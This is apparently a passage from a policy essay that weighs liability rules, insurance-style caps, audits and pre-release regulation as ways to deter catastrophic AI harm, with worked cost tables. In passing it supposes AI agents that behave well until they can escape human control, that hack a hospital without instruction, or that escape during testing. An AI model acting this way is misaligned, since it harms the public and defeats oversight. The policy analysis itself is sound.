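Weil accepts that the remedy would fail if warnings were rare. They may well be rare for the danger that worries him most, since an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

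A developer might also suppress the warnings without reducing the danger. If it trained its agent to stay out of hospitals, and the chance of a break-in fell from 20% to 2%, its expected punitive damages would fall from $1.6bn to $160m unless the court noticed and raised the award, even though the chance of a $2tn disaster might not have changed. Courts could respond by giving more weight to incidents whose prevention would also make the disaster less likely, but they would need to understand the technology well to identify them.

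The court also has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an expert persuades the jury that the danger in the example is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award rises from $8bn to $80bn. If the company's expert persuades it that the danger is 1 in 10,000, the award falls to $800m. Even if these two errors are equally common, they don't cancel out, because the average award is about $40bn, five times the correct amount. Weil's argument that inaccurate juries do little damage depends on their mistakes cancelling out. He wants safety researchers to develop better ways of measuring such risks. Until they do, his remedy could deter useful releases as easily as dangerous ones.

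### When waiting costs more than any award

Even perfectly accurate damages might not make a developer wait if, as in one version of the testing example, a rival would take its customers. Suppose two developers face the decision in the example, and Weil's remedy is in force. Each can release its agent now and expect to pay about $2bn in damages, or spend $1bn on containment and release it later. If only one waits, the other takes $5bn of its profits. Each developer's expected result is:

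| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | Loses $1bn | Loses $6bn |
| Developer releases now | Gains $3bn | Loses $2bn |

Whatever the rival does, a developer is $4bn better off releasing now. Both therefore release now and expect to lose $2bn each, although each would lose only $1bn if both waited. Expected damages would have to exceed $6bn, three times the harm, before either would wait on its own. But damages that high would also stop a developer with no close rival from releasing products worth more to society than the harm they risk.

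Anthropic took in nearly $8bn of revenue every six weeks in the third quarter of 2026, so the $5bn is not excessive for this industry.

Trout thinks the race among developers distorts their decisions more than their inability to pay does. Customers may reward a company whose chatbot stops inventing facts, but they can't see when a company has made a rare disaster less likely. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. A start-up that loses money every month may also worry less about a disaster that will probably never happen than about falling behind, which could drive its investors away within a year.

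Money may not be the main motive either. Trout notes that leaders of AI companies say the technology will transform or even end civilisation, and he thinks they mean it. A founder who believes that the winner of the race will decide humanity's future is unlikely to drop out over a few billion dollars in expected damages.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would impose strict liability for 100 deaths, $1bn of property damage, 500 serious injuries or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would add together harms that occur over twelve months. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified copies.

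The best argument for the bill is that victims can't see how a developer designed, trained and tested its model, so they may not be able to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. Under the bill, a chief executive also can't release a dangerous model hoping a jury will find that she took reasonable care. This should have the most effect on harms between $1bn and the company's total worth, which the company would have to pay for in full.

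It does much less about larger harms. In the $2tn example, the developer would still lose at most $400bn, and a single hospital break-in would fall far below the bill's threshold. The developer's expected loss would therefore remain about $400m, too little to justify spending $1bn on containment. The bill makes all the frontier developers behind a model jointly liable, which could give victims more money to claim, but probably not $2tn.

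Ramakrishnan shares the worry that strict liability would discourage developers from providing benefits they aren't paid for. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help criminals attack a power grid and help engineers protect one. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the attacks but earn nothing for those it prevents, so it might withhold a model that makes everyone safer on balance. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target Weil's proposed subsidies precisely enough to prevent this.

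### Why negligence can work better near bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, and so can survive a disaster. He illustrates this with a developer that has $5bn in assets, risks a $200bn catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. We can work out what each choice would cost from his figures. In the negligence column, we assume that a court would accept the $50m programme as reasonable care.

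| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost, strict liability | Company's expected cost, negligence | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic ($10m) | 1% | $60m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced ($50m) | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive ($200m) | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $400m |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme. Under a negligence rule it chooses the advanced one, which halves the danger. But the comprehensive programme would be best for society, and a court that compared costs and benefits correctly would treat that as reasonable care. The company would then go back to the basic programme, because that would cost it $60m and the comprehensive one would cost it $200m. A company that does nothing expects to lose only $100m, so no rule that takes only its assets can make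 it spend $200m.

A negligence rule may also change who has influence inside the company. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that thorough testing might save the company from ruin. She can't make that argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects the decision to depend more on businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the danger.

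He also suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company didn't employ independent investigators, or failed to take a precaution that a comparable developer used. Like other personal penalties, this liability would remain a threat even after the company ran out of money.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for audits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes rewarding developers for taking care before anything goes wrong. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and to audit, every year, the developers that chose to join. A developer that passed its audit couldn't be sued in tort for somebody else's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

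Ball's main argument is that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. A person who loses money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. If developers had to pay for every foreseeable misuse of a machine that can do almost any mental work, he thinks they could owe damages for almost anything. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

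The protection gives a chief executive a reason to pass the audit now, whereas a court judgment may come after she has left. But it is worth only as much as the liability it removes. If misuse were the only source of danger in the $2tn example, the protection would save no more than $400m on average, so the company still wouldn't spend $1bn on containment to get it. Ball's scheme therefore has the same limit as the lawsuits it would replace, and if courts were lenient towards developers, few would have reason to join.

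Another objection is that developers would choose their own auditors and might prefer lenient ones. To guard against this, Ball would let the government close an auditor that ignored violations. Every developer it had certified would then lose its protection, so developers would have reason to avoid careless auditors. But if one auditor certified most of the industry, officials might hesitate to close it, because that would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

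The scheme also covers only misuse by other people. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and defrauded strangers, which resembles the break-in at Hugging Face a year later. The developer might not be protected in the hospital case either, because the user asked only for an earlier appointment and the agent hacked without being told to.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear power operators owe after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think similar caps could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, though they note that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power because he wants liability to prevent disasters, and he thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims.

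### Rules that apply before release

Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence law can handle catastrophes on its own, so he would add compulsory investigation and outside checks before release. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to appear.

The best argument for such rules is that they don't depend on what the company can pay. If a regulator can block a release, the chief executive has to add the containment whether her company is worth $5bn or $400bn. The regulator can also act before there has been a disaster or even a warning incident. If it makes both developers in the race add the containment before release, each loses $1bn and neither takes the other's customers. But an American regulator couldn't require this of a Chinese rival unless the two governments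 agreed.

Weil mainly objects that a regulator can't require precautions that nobody has invented. He also blames regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in America. Ball doubts that the government could keep up with the technology. He cites the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was short of money and used outdated computer systems even though both parties supported its work.

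Ramakrishnan's proposal partly avoids this objection, because a regulator can require a developer to look for dangers, and can check how hard it looked, without knowing what it will find. If the tests do find something, deciding whether to allow the release is harder, because the regulator would have to judge the size of an unprecedented risk, as a court would under Weil's remedy. But the regulator could ask for more tests first. Weil himself says that if warning incidents turn out to be unlikely, the law may need to fall back on approval before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.
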